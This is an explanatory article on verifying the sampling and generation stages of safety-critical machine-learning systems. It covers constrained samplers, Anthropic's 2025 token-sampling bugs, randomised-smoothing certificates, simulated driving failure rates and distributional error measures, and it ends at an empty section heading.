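# Verifying the sampling and generation stages of safety-critical machine-learning systems

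## What is a sampler, and where does a safety-critical system use one?

A sampler is a program that returns items at random, each with some probability. Many machine-learning systems use one. A language model produces text through a series of random draws, an image generator starts from random noise, and engineers often test driving software on thousands of randomly generated traffic scenes. The sampling code can be faulty even when the system's neural network (a mathematical function fitted to example data) is sound. Verifying a sampler means checking that it returns items with the right probabilities. This combines statistics with software verification, which has mostly dealt with programs that always give the same answer to the same input.

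### Safety-critical components and verification

A component is safety-critical when an error in it can injure or kill someone. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) makes the distinction by the consequences of errors. A phone's owner can delete a blurred photo, and users barely notice an odd word from a translation service, but similar errors in medical diagnosis or a self-driving car can cause failures that nobody can reverse or ignore.

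Verification means producing evidence that a component meets a stated requirement. Formal verification, the strictest kind, aims at mathematical proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The procedure returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

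The standard example from aviation is ACAS Xu, an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks take five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and return one of five advisories. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite one of the nine properties that its engineers wrote down, which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing. A verifier looks for any input that meets this condition and produces the forbidden advice. For driving, Seshia and colleagues suggest requiring the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving, because it is so hard to write a precise specification of the pedestrian detector alone. In medicine, a program that reads scans might be required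 never to change its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" because of a slight change in brightness.

We can check each of these requirements on a single run by looking at one input and one output. Checking single runs isn't enough for a sampler, as a small example shows.

### Targets, constraints and seeds

Suppose a team wants random traffic scenes for a driving simulator and describes each scene by three yes/no variables: whether it is night, whether low sun shines into the camera, and whether a pedestrian is in the road. A rule that night and low sun cannot occur together excludes two of the eight combinations. The team gives each of the other six a weight for how often it should appear relative to the rest.

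| Night | Low sun | Pedestrian | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.8 | 40% |
| no | no | yes | 0.4 | 20% |
| no | yes | no | 0.2 | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 5% |
| yes | no | no | 0.4 | 20% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 | 5% |

The weights add up to 2.0, and dividing each weight by that total gives the last column. This column is the target distribution, which gives the probability with which the sampler should return each item. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, call this task constrained sampling. The input is a set of constraints on variables and a weight for every assignment of values to those variables. The output is an assignment σ that satisfies the constraints, returned with probability wt(σ) / Σ wt(σ′), where the sum runs over all valid assignments. A sampler that achieves exactly these probabilities is an *ideal sampler*.

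The randomness usually comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so engineers can replay a failed test. To turn a number into a scene, the sampler lays the six probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the scene whose interval contains the number. The first scene's interval runs from 0 to 0.40, the second's to 0.60, the third's to 0.70 and the fourth's to 0.75. If the generator produces 0.73, the sampler returns the fourth scene, a daytime scene with low sun and a pedestrian in the road.

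Suppose a coding error makes the stretch from 0.70 to 0.75 return the third scene instead of the fourth. Every scene still obeys the rule, and the simulator runs without errors. But the car never meets a pedestrian against low sun, which may well be the scene the team cared about most. Checking a few outputs would not reveal the error, because even a correct sampler fails to produce that scene in twenty draws about 36% of the time.

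### Where randomness enters the pipeline

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes a pipeline that runs from data preparation through training to deployment. Finding the samplers requires dividing this pipeline into smaller stages: data selection, training, the trained network, the random draw, the filtering of outputs, and the surrounding system.

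Engineers commonly pick at random which examples to train on and which to hold back for testing. Training typically begins from random internal numbers and runs through the examples in shuffled order. Urban and Miné call this phase highly non-deterministic and contrast it with the predictability required in traditional safety-critical development. But all of these random choices happen before release, and they produce one fixed network that people can examine for as long as they like. Once frozen, the network ordinarily gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

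The random draw is different because it happens afresh at every use. A proof about the frozen network covers the numbers that go into the draw, but not whether the drawing code handles them correctly. This gap is easy to miss because model verification comes before model deployment in the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues set out. If engineers attach a sampler while building the model into a larger product, they do so after the model's main checks.

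The next stage is filtering, which typically involves no randomness of its own but still changes the distribution. In the traffic example, a filter might reject every scene without a pedestrian and trigger another draw. Three scenes survive, with a combined weight of 0.6, and the clear daytime scene with a pedestrian goes from 20% of the output to 67%. A team that checked only the sampler would have the wrong probabilities for the scenes that reach the simulator. The last stage is the surrounding system, which may include sensors, brakes, clinicians or other drivers. Seshia and colleagues note that a verifier may have to model other vehicles and people as random processes too.

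### Four samplers in use

A Bayesian model starts with a prior (probabilities for the possible explanations before any evidence) and revises it into a posterior (the probabilities afterwards). In a diagnostic program, the explanations might be combinations of diseases. There are far too many to list, so the program draws a few thousand from the posterior and reports what share of them include, say, sepsis. If the sampler draws combinations with the wrong probabilities, that share is wrong even though the medical model is right. Meel and colleagues point out that this is constrained sampling, with the prior expressed as weights and the evidence as constraints. As with the filter above, ruling out some combinations scales up the probabilities of the rest.

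A generator of test scenarios produces evidence that a car is safe. It is not part of the car, so a fault in it makes the evidence misleading without changing the car. Seshia and colleagues recommend a technique called control improvisation for such generators. The technique puts three requirements on the output. A hard constraint defines which scenarios are legal, a soft constraint sets how closely they must resemble real ones, and a randomness requirement restricts the distribution they come from.

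Diffusion models generate outputs by removing noise. During training, a network learns to estimate how much noise someone has mixed into an example. To generate an image, the program fills a grid with random numbers, has the network estimate the noise, and subtracts part of it. Many versions then add a little fresh noise. The program repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps until an image is left. If the grid holds positions over time instead of pixels, the result is a trajectory, such as a path for a robot arm or a car. The target distribution is defined only by the training examples that the outputs should resemble, not by a written formula.

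With a language model, the target is explicit, at least at each step. The network takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Separate code draws one token, often after adjusting the probabilities to make the text more or less varied, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats. A long answer takes thousands of draws, and each one affects all the probabilities after it.

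### Why fast samplers usually come without a proof

A program can list every valid combination of three variables and look up the answer, but seventy variables can have 2⁷⁰ combinations, which would take a computer about 37,000 years to list at a billion per second. Meel and colleagues say that practical problems are often much larger, so a usable sampler has to draw valid combinations without listing them all.

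The main family of methods for doing so is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts at some item and takes random steps from item to item, under rules which ensure that, in the long run, it visits each item as often as the target requires. For some problems, a walk of manageable length provably suffices (such a chain is called *rapidly mixing*), but Meel and colleagues write that designing such a chain is infeasible for most distributions of practical interest. Developers therefore use heuristics, which seem to work but lack the guarantee. The same happens with other approaches, such as simulated annealing and variational methods. Developers then try to show by experiment that the results look right. But a statistically sound comparison with the target, done in the ordinary way, needs a number of draws that grows with the number of possible items, so size is again a problem.

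Meel and colleagues tested whether faster samplers are less accurate, running three samplers on 72 benchmark problems from earlier research. wUniGen, which has a proof that its probabilities are close to the target, could handle only 35. wQuicksampler and wSTS, which have no such proof, handled all 72. The team's testing program, Barbarik2, accepted wUniGen on all 35 of its problems but rejected wQuicksampler on 68 and wSTS on 62. Barbarik2 can be wrong, but at the settings used, a sampler with every probability within 10% of its target should fail at most one test in five, or about 14 out of 72, so chance doesn't explain these figures. The benchmarks are logical formulas that researchers use to compare samplers and weren't chosen to represent deployed systems, so these results don't show how often samplers in medical or driving products fail.

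### The call for randomised formal methods

Seshia and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2016, as a white paper for a workshop on AI safety. Their five principles for verified AI include a call for "randomized formal methods", meaning randomised algorithms that generate test inputs subject to formal constraints and requirements on the distribution. They call for building good samplers rather than testing existing ones. They say these generators rely on recent progress in constrained random sampling. If the underlying sampler is wrong, the generator's guarantee about its distribution no longer holds.

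Meel and colleagues present their tester as part of the same programme. Their paper opens with automated decisions in medicine, aeronautics, criminal sentencing and the military, and closes by stating that using a technique in a safety-critical domain "necessitates appropriate verification methodology". They describe their work as a step towards such a methodology, covering one core component. They also warn that, because their analysis is probabilistic, anyone who adopts it in practice will need carefully designed frameworks to handle failures. This warning matters as much as the contribution, because the test sometimes gives the wrong verdict.

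### What the verification field mostly checks

Most research on verifying machine learning does not address sampling or generation. In April 2021 Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning apply to trained neural networks, and that only a few deal with data preparation or training. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual problem as checking whether the network's output meets a postcondition Q for every input that meets a precondition P. This does not cover how often an output occurs. The network being checked is also a translation of the original into a standard file format, and it can behave differently from the program that finally runs.

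The finding is five years old, but later work supports it. At a workshop in October 2025, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues again reported, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, that most research concerns trained networks and that few approaches consider the entire pipeline. They added that even defining the properties worth verifying is harder for generative models. The field's annual competition has the same focus on trained networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

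One tool in the competition, NNV, does use random sampling. It first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs to look for a counterexample. For larger networks it also has conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee depends on the sampled inputs coming from the distribution it assumes, so here too the evidence of safety depends partly on a sampler.

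The most recent survey, Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (February 2026), reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and sorted them into eight categories. Some of these, such as runtime verification and shielding, cover methods that act while the system is operating, so the field isn't limited to inspecting frozen networks. The survey identifies integration with training as a continuing gap. Sampler testing is not one of the eight categories, but this may reflect how the studies were selected. The review kept only articles that explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification, so it could have missed work described as distribution testing.

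There is at least one partial exception on the training side. *TorchLean* (2026) is a framework for writing neural networks in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). It covers data loaders, optimisers and complete training loops as well as the finished network, so the training program could also be formally verified. Its stated motivation is still the usual one of certifying the robustness and safety properties of networks.

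## What goes wrong when the sampling stage is left unchecked?

A faulty sampler can degrade a product's output and can also make safety evidence about another system unreliable. The fullest public account of degraded output comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The examples of unreliable safety evidence come from image classification and simulated driving.

### Anthropic's token-generation faults

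In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three infrastructure faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The other two affected how the system generated tokens, and neither involved a change to the trained networks.

On 25 August the company deployed a misconfiguration to some of its servers that run on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

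The other token fault began with new code for selecting tokens, deployed on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). The code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. This bug could make the selection step drop the token to which the network had given the highest probability. Engineers confirmed this on the model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though they could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

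The two faults need different checks. The misconfiguration made the probabilities wrong before sampling, so even perfect sampling would have produced stray Thai characters. Detecting it requires a separate, trusted computation of the probabilities. The compiler fault could cause a wrong selection even when the probabilities were right, so comparing each token with the server's own probabilities could expose it.

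### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's sampler uses top-p selection, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999 to keep out nonsense. Suppose five candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and the threshold is 0.99. The first three add up to 98% and the fourth brings the total to 99.5%, so the sampler discards the fifth, rescales the probabilities of the other four and draws one of them.

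Ranking is slow when a model is spread over tens of chips, because the chips have to exchange data. Engineers had therefore used an approximate version of top-k selection, an operation that finds the k most probable tokens for some fixed number k. The approximate version is faster because it may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, which hardly matter, but losing the most probable token is a serious error. If the 70% token in the example is lost, it can't appear in the output, and when the code rescales the three that remain, the second token goes from 20% to 68%.

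This fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how varied the text is, and at zero the program should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

The cause turned out to be a mismatch between number formats. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits to save time. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can hold only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds both 0.400 and 0.401 to 0.4004, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Suppose one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.401 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose stored 16-bit probability is at least that high. The most probable token is stored as 0.4004, so it is dropped.

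In August 2025 engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. They also removed the December workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The rewrite was sound, but removing the workaround exposed a separate fault in the approximate top-k operation, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

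The newly exposed fault was hard to pin down because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k selection, which no longer slowed the system down as much as it once had, and moved some further operations to 32-bit precision.

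### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ordinarily ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray token early in an answer doesn't change the conclusion, the answer can still pass a benchmark that scores only the conclusion.

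The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a sampling fault. For example, if a model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that ruins one answer in a hundred lowers the score by about 0.8 points, which is too small to detect reliably in a single run. Safety evaluations that count harmful answers have the same limitation.

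Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by restricting which conversations engineers could read. So did the routing fault, which was producing complaints of its own and became much worse after a routine change on 29 August, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. In response, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and added tests for unexpected characters.

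Claude was a general-purpose service, and the harm described was poor answers, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such faults occur in medical or driving products. Developers of safety-critical systems usually control changes more tightly, which might have kept the rewritten code out. Still, a clinical product using the same chips, compiler and selection code could have had the same fault. A proof about the trained network would have stayed true throughout the incident while users received corrupted text. The model's ability to recover from a wrong token doesn't help if another program acts on that token alone, such as the number in a drug dose.

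### Certificates computed from random noise

Users noticed the sampling fault that produced Thai characters. Such a fault is harder to spot when the output is a safety figure, because a wrong number can look as plausible as a right one.

Randomised smoothing produces figures of this kind. It addresses a weakness of image classifiers: an attacker can often alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives a different answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for the method with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier's answer is whichever class the old one is most likely to give when the program adds random noise to the image. The noise has a standard deviation σ, which sets its strength.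 To certify one image, the program does the following:

1. It makes 100 noisy copies of the image, classifies each one and picks the most common class as the likely winner.
2. It makes 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many fall into that class.
3. From the count it computes a lower bound, p, on the class's true probability. The method allows at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
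4. If p is above one half, it reports the class and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it declines to answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a scan are classified as "healthy". The lower bound is then about 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No alteration smaller than that can change the new classifier's answer. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. A radius of 1 allows changes of 80 brightness levels out of 255 to ten pixels, or 8 levels to a thousand pixels.

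The formula is based on the worst case because sampling establishes only that the winning class has probability at least p when the noise is centred on the original image. Cohen and colleagues show that the most fragile classifier consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the winning class's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In the example, the winning class's probability is still about 91% after a move of 0.5. It reaches one half at d = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

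The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the method works on networks of any size, but it does assume that the noise is Gaussian with the stated σ. Suppose a scaling error makes the sampler draw noise with σ = 0.25 while the rest of the program uses 0.5, and the classifier's boundary is a flat surface 0.58 away from the image. Correct noise would leave 88% of the copies on the right side, giving a radius of 0.58, the exact distance to the boundary. The weaker noise leaves 99% on the right side, so the program reports 1.16, twice the true distance. Drawing more copies only narrows the estimate around the wrong value. The 0.1% error allowance covers chance variation in the draws, not faults in the generator.

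Certifying a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels in this way uses about 15 billion random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed that deliberately altered random numbers can falsify such certificates and still pass the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. They also remarked that people in the field rarely check how Gaussian their noise is. Such faults can also arise by accident, as happened with floating-point errors in privacy software.

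### Failure rates from simulated driving

Developers of self-driving cars use simulation because crashes are too rare for their rate to be measured cheaply on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the figure that such testing should estimate as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random, with each scenario as likely as it is in real operation. If engineers sort the scenarios into types, this probability is θ = Σ θᵢOpᵢ, where θᵢ is the car's failure rate within type i and Opᵢ is that type's share of real driving.

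If a sampler draws scenarios with the wrong frequencies, the shares in this sum are wrong. In the six traffic scenes described earlier, low sun and a pedestrian should occur together 5% of the time. If the car fails in 2% of those scenes and in 0.1% of all others, the true failure rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.195%. The coding error replaces the pedestrian scene with an empty road in low sun, so the simulator reports a failure rate of 0.1%, about half the true rate.

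Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) measured a much larger effect in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. They tested the same simulated car in two simulations of highway traffic. One was SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, with its driver model tuned to real driving data. The other was their own simulator, which chooses each surrounding driver's next action at random, according to frequencies measured in about 8,200 hours of real driving. They adjusted those frequencies to keep small errors from building up over a long run. They compared each simulator with real traffic using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

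| | SUMO | Data-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real speeds | 0.755 | 0.147 |
| Distance from real gaps between vehicles | 0.659 | 0.197 |
| Crashes in 5 million runs of 400 metres | 0 | 276 |

An analyst who saw only the SUMO result could state with 95% confidence that the car crashes in fewer than one run in 1.6 million. In the other simulator, it crashes about once in 18,000 runs, roughly 90 times that limit. The analyst's calculation would be correct, but only for SUMO's traffic, which Yan and colleagues say is designed to be free of accidents.

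The experiment shows that the choice of traffic can change a test car's record from hundreds of crashes to none. It doesn't show which crash rate is right, because the team did not compare either rate with real crashes and the car was a simple research model. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of about one crash per million miles for human drivers. The test car had 276 crashes in roughly 1.2 million miles in the data-based traffic, so the car drove very badly, the traffic was too dangerous, or both.

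The 2023 paper also includes the missing comparison with real crashes. Its simulator reproduces a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and over about 15,000 simulated hours it produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, against 1.21 in reality. The rates are very close partly because Yan and colleagues used real crash statistics to calibrate the component that controls how often dangerous manoeuvres go ahead. The match shows that a simulator can be fitted to a known crash rate, which is a weaker result than predicting an unknown one.

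According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), an estimated crash rate is unbiased only if both ordinary driving behaviour and the frequency of dangerous events match real data. Realistic everyday driving doesn't guarantee realistic crash rates, so the paper's method also scales the probabilities of human errors to fit crash records. This scaling relies on the assumption that crashes rise in direct proportion to errors.

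Running a biased simulator for longer doesn't remove its bias. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between simulated and road-tested failure rates into chance variation in each of the two samples and the simulator's own bias. Extra runs reduce only the chance variation. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. Confidence is 83% at first and 91% after twice as many runs, and it reaches the target only after engineers improve the simulator. Two points is a generous margin for a rate of 3.4%, and the researchers warn that a small road sample of rare failures will usually contain none, so an inaccurate simulator could also pass.

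### How closely generated scenarios match real ones

Newer generators use neural networks to generate crash scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CrashSim. Given an ordinary traffic scene, a model that handles both images and text suggests a likely conflict. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to guide a diffusion model that generates the vehicles' paths.

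Peng and colleagues compared CrashSim's mix of crash types with US crash statistics, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. The distance was 0.093, which means the combined share of some group of crash types is off by 9.3 percentage points. It rose to 0.281 without the component that interprets the scene. The output contains too many lane-change conflicts, which the team attributes to the source scenes, where many cars drive in adjacent lanes. Emergency reactions such as braking also take up less of a generated crash sequence than of a real one (22% compared with 32%).

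Generators of written crash records have similar problems. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) reports an audit in which one of three generators failed every comparison with the US database of fatal crashes, including weather, lighting, rural or urban location, and severity of injury. That generator builds each record one field at a time with decision trees, and it produced the common categories too often. The audit did not reject a baseline designed to preserve the real patterns, so the test does not fail everything.

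A team may also depart from real traffic deliberately, because it learns little from testing on empty roads. The example suite in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight and night 1.25 times. Such a mismatch does no harm if the team corrects for it afterwards. For example, a team might draw the scene with low sun and a pedestrian half the time instead of 5% of the time. It would then count each failure in that scene as 0.1 failures and each failure elsewhere as 1.9, which brings the estimate back to 0.195%. The correction works only if the team knows the real frequencies and the sampler used the probabilities the team asked for.

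The 2021 review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* explains that estimating a failure rate requires knowing how likely each scenario is to occur, and notes that some studies just assume every parameter value is equally likely. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, which ranks driving software, for adding up failures from different kinds of test without explaining how the mix relates to real traffic. It also cites DoppelTest, a generator that produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed in details irrelevant to the car's driving. An accident rate of 16%, calculated from 52 out of 330, would therefore mostly reflect repeated scenarios.

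### Would ordinary software testing catch these faults?

Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, would probably have caught some of the bugs behind Claude's 2025 performance problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests". He pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, and that the company's planned remedies relied on more evaluations.

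This objection is strong for the compiler fault. The selection step must keep the most probable token, and a test can check this without statistics by comparing the result with an exact calculation on an ordinary processor, where the same code worked correctly. Trying many batch sizes might well have exposed the fault before it affected users. But the fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations, so a test of the selection step alone could have missed it. A reliable test would have had to run the complete production program on the real chips.

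Simple statistical tests would also catch some errors in the probabilities. Measuring the spread of a few hundred noise values would show that σ was 0.25 instead of 0.5. A correct traffic sampler would miss a scene with 5% probability in 100 draws only about 0.6% of the time, so a missing scene would soon be strong evidence of an error. But counting works there because there are only six scenes, and it is infeasible for the far larger problems described earlier.

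SUMO, by contrast, had no bug. It generated the orderly traffic its designers intended and could have passed every unit test they wrote. Using that traffic to estimate a crash rate would be a mistake, and detecting that mistake requires data on real driving.

The objection is right that software testing already has statistical tools. One established method is operational testing, which, as Zhao and colleagues explain, draws test cases at random with the frequencies expected in real use and estimates reliability from the share that fail. But operational testing depends on a sampler to choose the cases, and if that sampler is faulty, the reliability estimate can be wrong even when every individual test gives the correct result.

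## What does it mean to certify a randomised generator?

One bad run is enough to show that a deterministic program is faulty, but the requirement on a sampler is distributional, meaning it concerns how often each output occurs. Chakraborty and Meel (2019) point out in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* that one output is usually not enough to show that the probabilities are wrong, because a correct sampler could also have produced it.

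Distributional requirements are also harder to check by calculation. A verifier can find a bug in a deterministic program by searching for one bad input. To find the probability that a generator produces a given item, it has to count the random inputs that lead to that item. Meel notes in the lecture slides *Distribution Testing* that even simple verification problems for probabilistic systems are as hard as the hardest counting problems of this kind (#P-hard), while the corresponding problems for ordinary programs are search problems (NP-hard), which researchers generally believe to be easier.

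### Valid outputs with the wrong frequencies

A sampler can pass every check on its individual outputs and still be useless. If the traffic sampler always returned the daytime scene with no low sun and no pedestrian, it would never break the rule against low sun at night, but the car would be tested in only that one scene.

A fault like this occurred in real hardware. In October 2025 AMD disclosed that RDSEED, an instruction programs use to request random numbers, could return 0 "at a rate inconsistent with randomness" on its Zen 5 processors while signalling that the request had succeeded. Zero is a legitimate random number, so a program that checked one number at a time had no reason to reject it.

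Language models make the same kind of error when a prompt asks them to choose at random. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. Any one of these questions could still be good, because the error is in how the answers are distributed across the whole set.

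The code that draws the tokens may have worked correctly. At the settings used, it should draw from the network's own probabilities, and those didn't match the instruction. The same system can therefore be a correct sampler for one target distribution and a bad one for another, so a certificate is meaningless unless it names the target.

Checking an average isn't enough either. In another task, the prompt asked for people whose heights averaged 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The six models' averages were all within about 4 cm of the target, but their standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm, so very short and very tall people were far too rare.

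The draws should also be independent of each other, so correct frequencies alone are not sufficient. A generator that repeated A, B, C, D would return each letter exactly a quarter of the time, yet anyone could predict the next one. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 language models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. The models did somewhat better when they wrote 1,000 numbers in a single response, with the median model passing on 7% of the distributions. The team attributes the difference to the models adjusting to the numbers they had already written, which an independent sampler would not do.

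### Two measures of error

Practical samplers rarely match their targets exactly, so a certificate needs a measure of how far off a sampler may be. Let Q(x) be the target probability of item x and P(x) the probability with which the sampler actually returns it. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, define the two usual measures as follows:

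- Total variation distance: d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where the sum runs over all items.
- Multiplicative distance: the largest value of |P(x)/Q(x) − 1| for any item.

Suppose a generator should return each of four items a quarter of the time.

| Item | Target | Generator | Difference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | +20% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
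| D | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −20% |

The absolute differences add up to 0.10, and half of that gives a total variation distance of 0.05. The halving makes the formula agree with the earlier definition, the largest difference in probability for any one set of outcomes. In the example, the set containing only A has probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, and no other set differs by more. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) uses the equivalence of the formula and the definition in one of its proofs.

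The multiplicative distance is 20%. A sampler is multiplicatively close to its target, with tolerance ε, if (1 − ε)Q(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ (1 + ε)Q(x) for every item x. Such a sampler never returns an item whose target probability is zero.

Multiplicative closeness is a stronger condition than closeness in total variation distance. If every probability is within 20% of its target, the total variation distance can't exceed 0.10, but a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee small relative errors. The traffic sampler's coding error gives a total variation distance of 0.05, the same as for the four-item generator, but the missing scene has a relative error of 100%.

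Published definitions vary, so it helps to check the formula behind any reported distance. Some papers omit the ½ from total variation distance and report the ℓ1 distance, which is twice as large. For the second measure, Meel's slides use the largest difference between two probabilities instead of the largest ratio. If 2⁷⁰ items should be equally likely, a sampler that never returned half of them and returned the others twice as often as it should would score only 2⁻⁷⁰ on that formula, although its total variation distance would be 0.5.

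### A hazard of one in a billion

The choice of measure matters most for rare, dangerous outputs. Suppose a generator should produce a hazardous output with probability one in a billion. If we know only that its total variation distance from the target is at most 0.01, it may produce the hazard about 1% of the time, because that much probability could have shifted to the hazard from harmless outputs. If we know that every probability is within 10% of its target, the hazard's probability is at most 1.1 in a billion, a limit about nine million times smaller.

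Total variation distance can still support a safety argument. Suppose a larger program uses the sampler, and a bad event may result. Meel cites a well-known result that replacing the target distribution with the sampler's own changes the probability of that event by at most the total variation distance, whatever the program does with the samples. If an accident rate of one in a thousand is acceptable, a distance of 0.0001 is probably fine, since it adds at most one in ten thousand. For a limit of one in a billion, the distance would have to be about a billionth. Counting hazards would also be impractical, because it would take about three billion hazard-free draws to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

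A multiplicative requirement can be stricter than necessary. AMD suggested, as one workaround, that software treat a 0 from RDSEED as a failure and try again. A correct 16-bit generator returns 0 once in 65,536 draws on average, but with this workaround it never does. The relative error in the probability of 0 is therefore 100%, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution is only 0.000015, and most programs would be unaffected.

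Some applications need only a lower limit on each item's probability. Chakraborty and Meel list a weaker kind of sampler, a near-uniform generator, which returns each of N items with probability at least c/N for some fixed c between 0 and 1. With c = ½, every scenario is at least half as likely to be returned as it would be under uniform sampling. This may be enough for a team looking for bugs, which mainly wants to avoid missing any scenario, but it isn't enough for estimating a failure rate, because some scenarios may still be heavily overrepresented.

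Errors also build up over many draws. A total variation distance of 0.0001 per draw can grow to about 0.1 over 1,000 draws. In the worst case, where every error is in the same direction, a language model whose token probabilities are all within 1% of their targets could make a particular 1,000-token text about 21,000 times as likely as it should be (1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000). A certificate for single draws may therefore guarantee very little about a long output.

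### Why not fix the seed?

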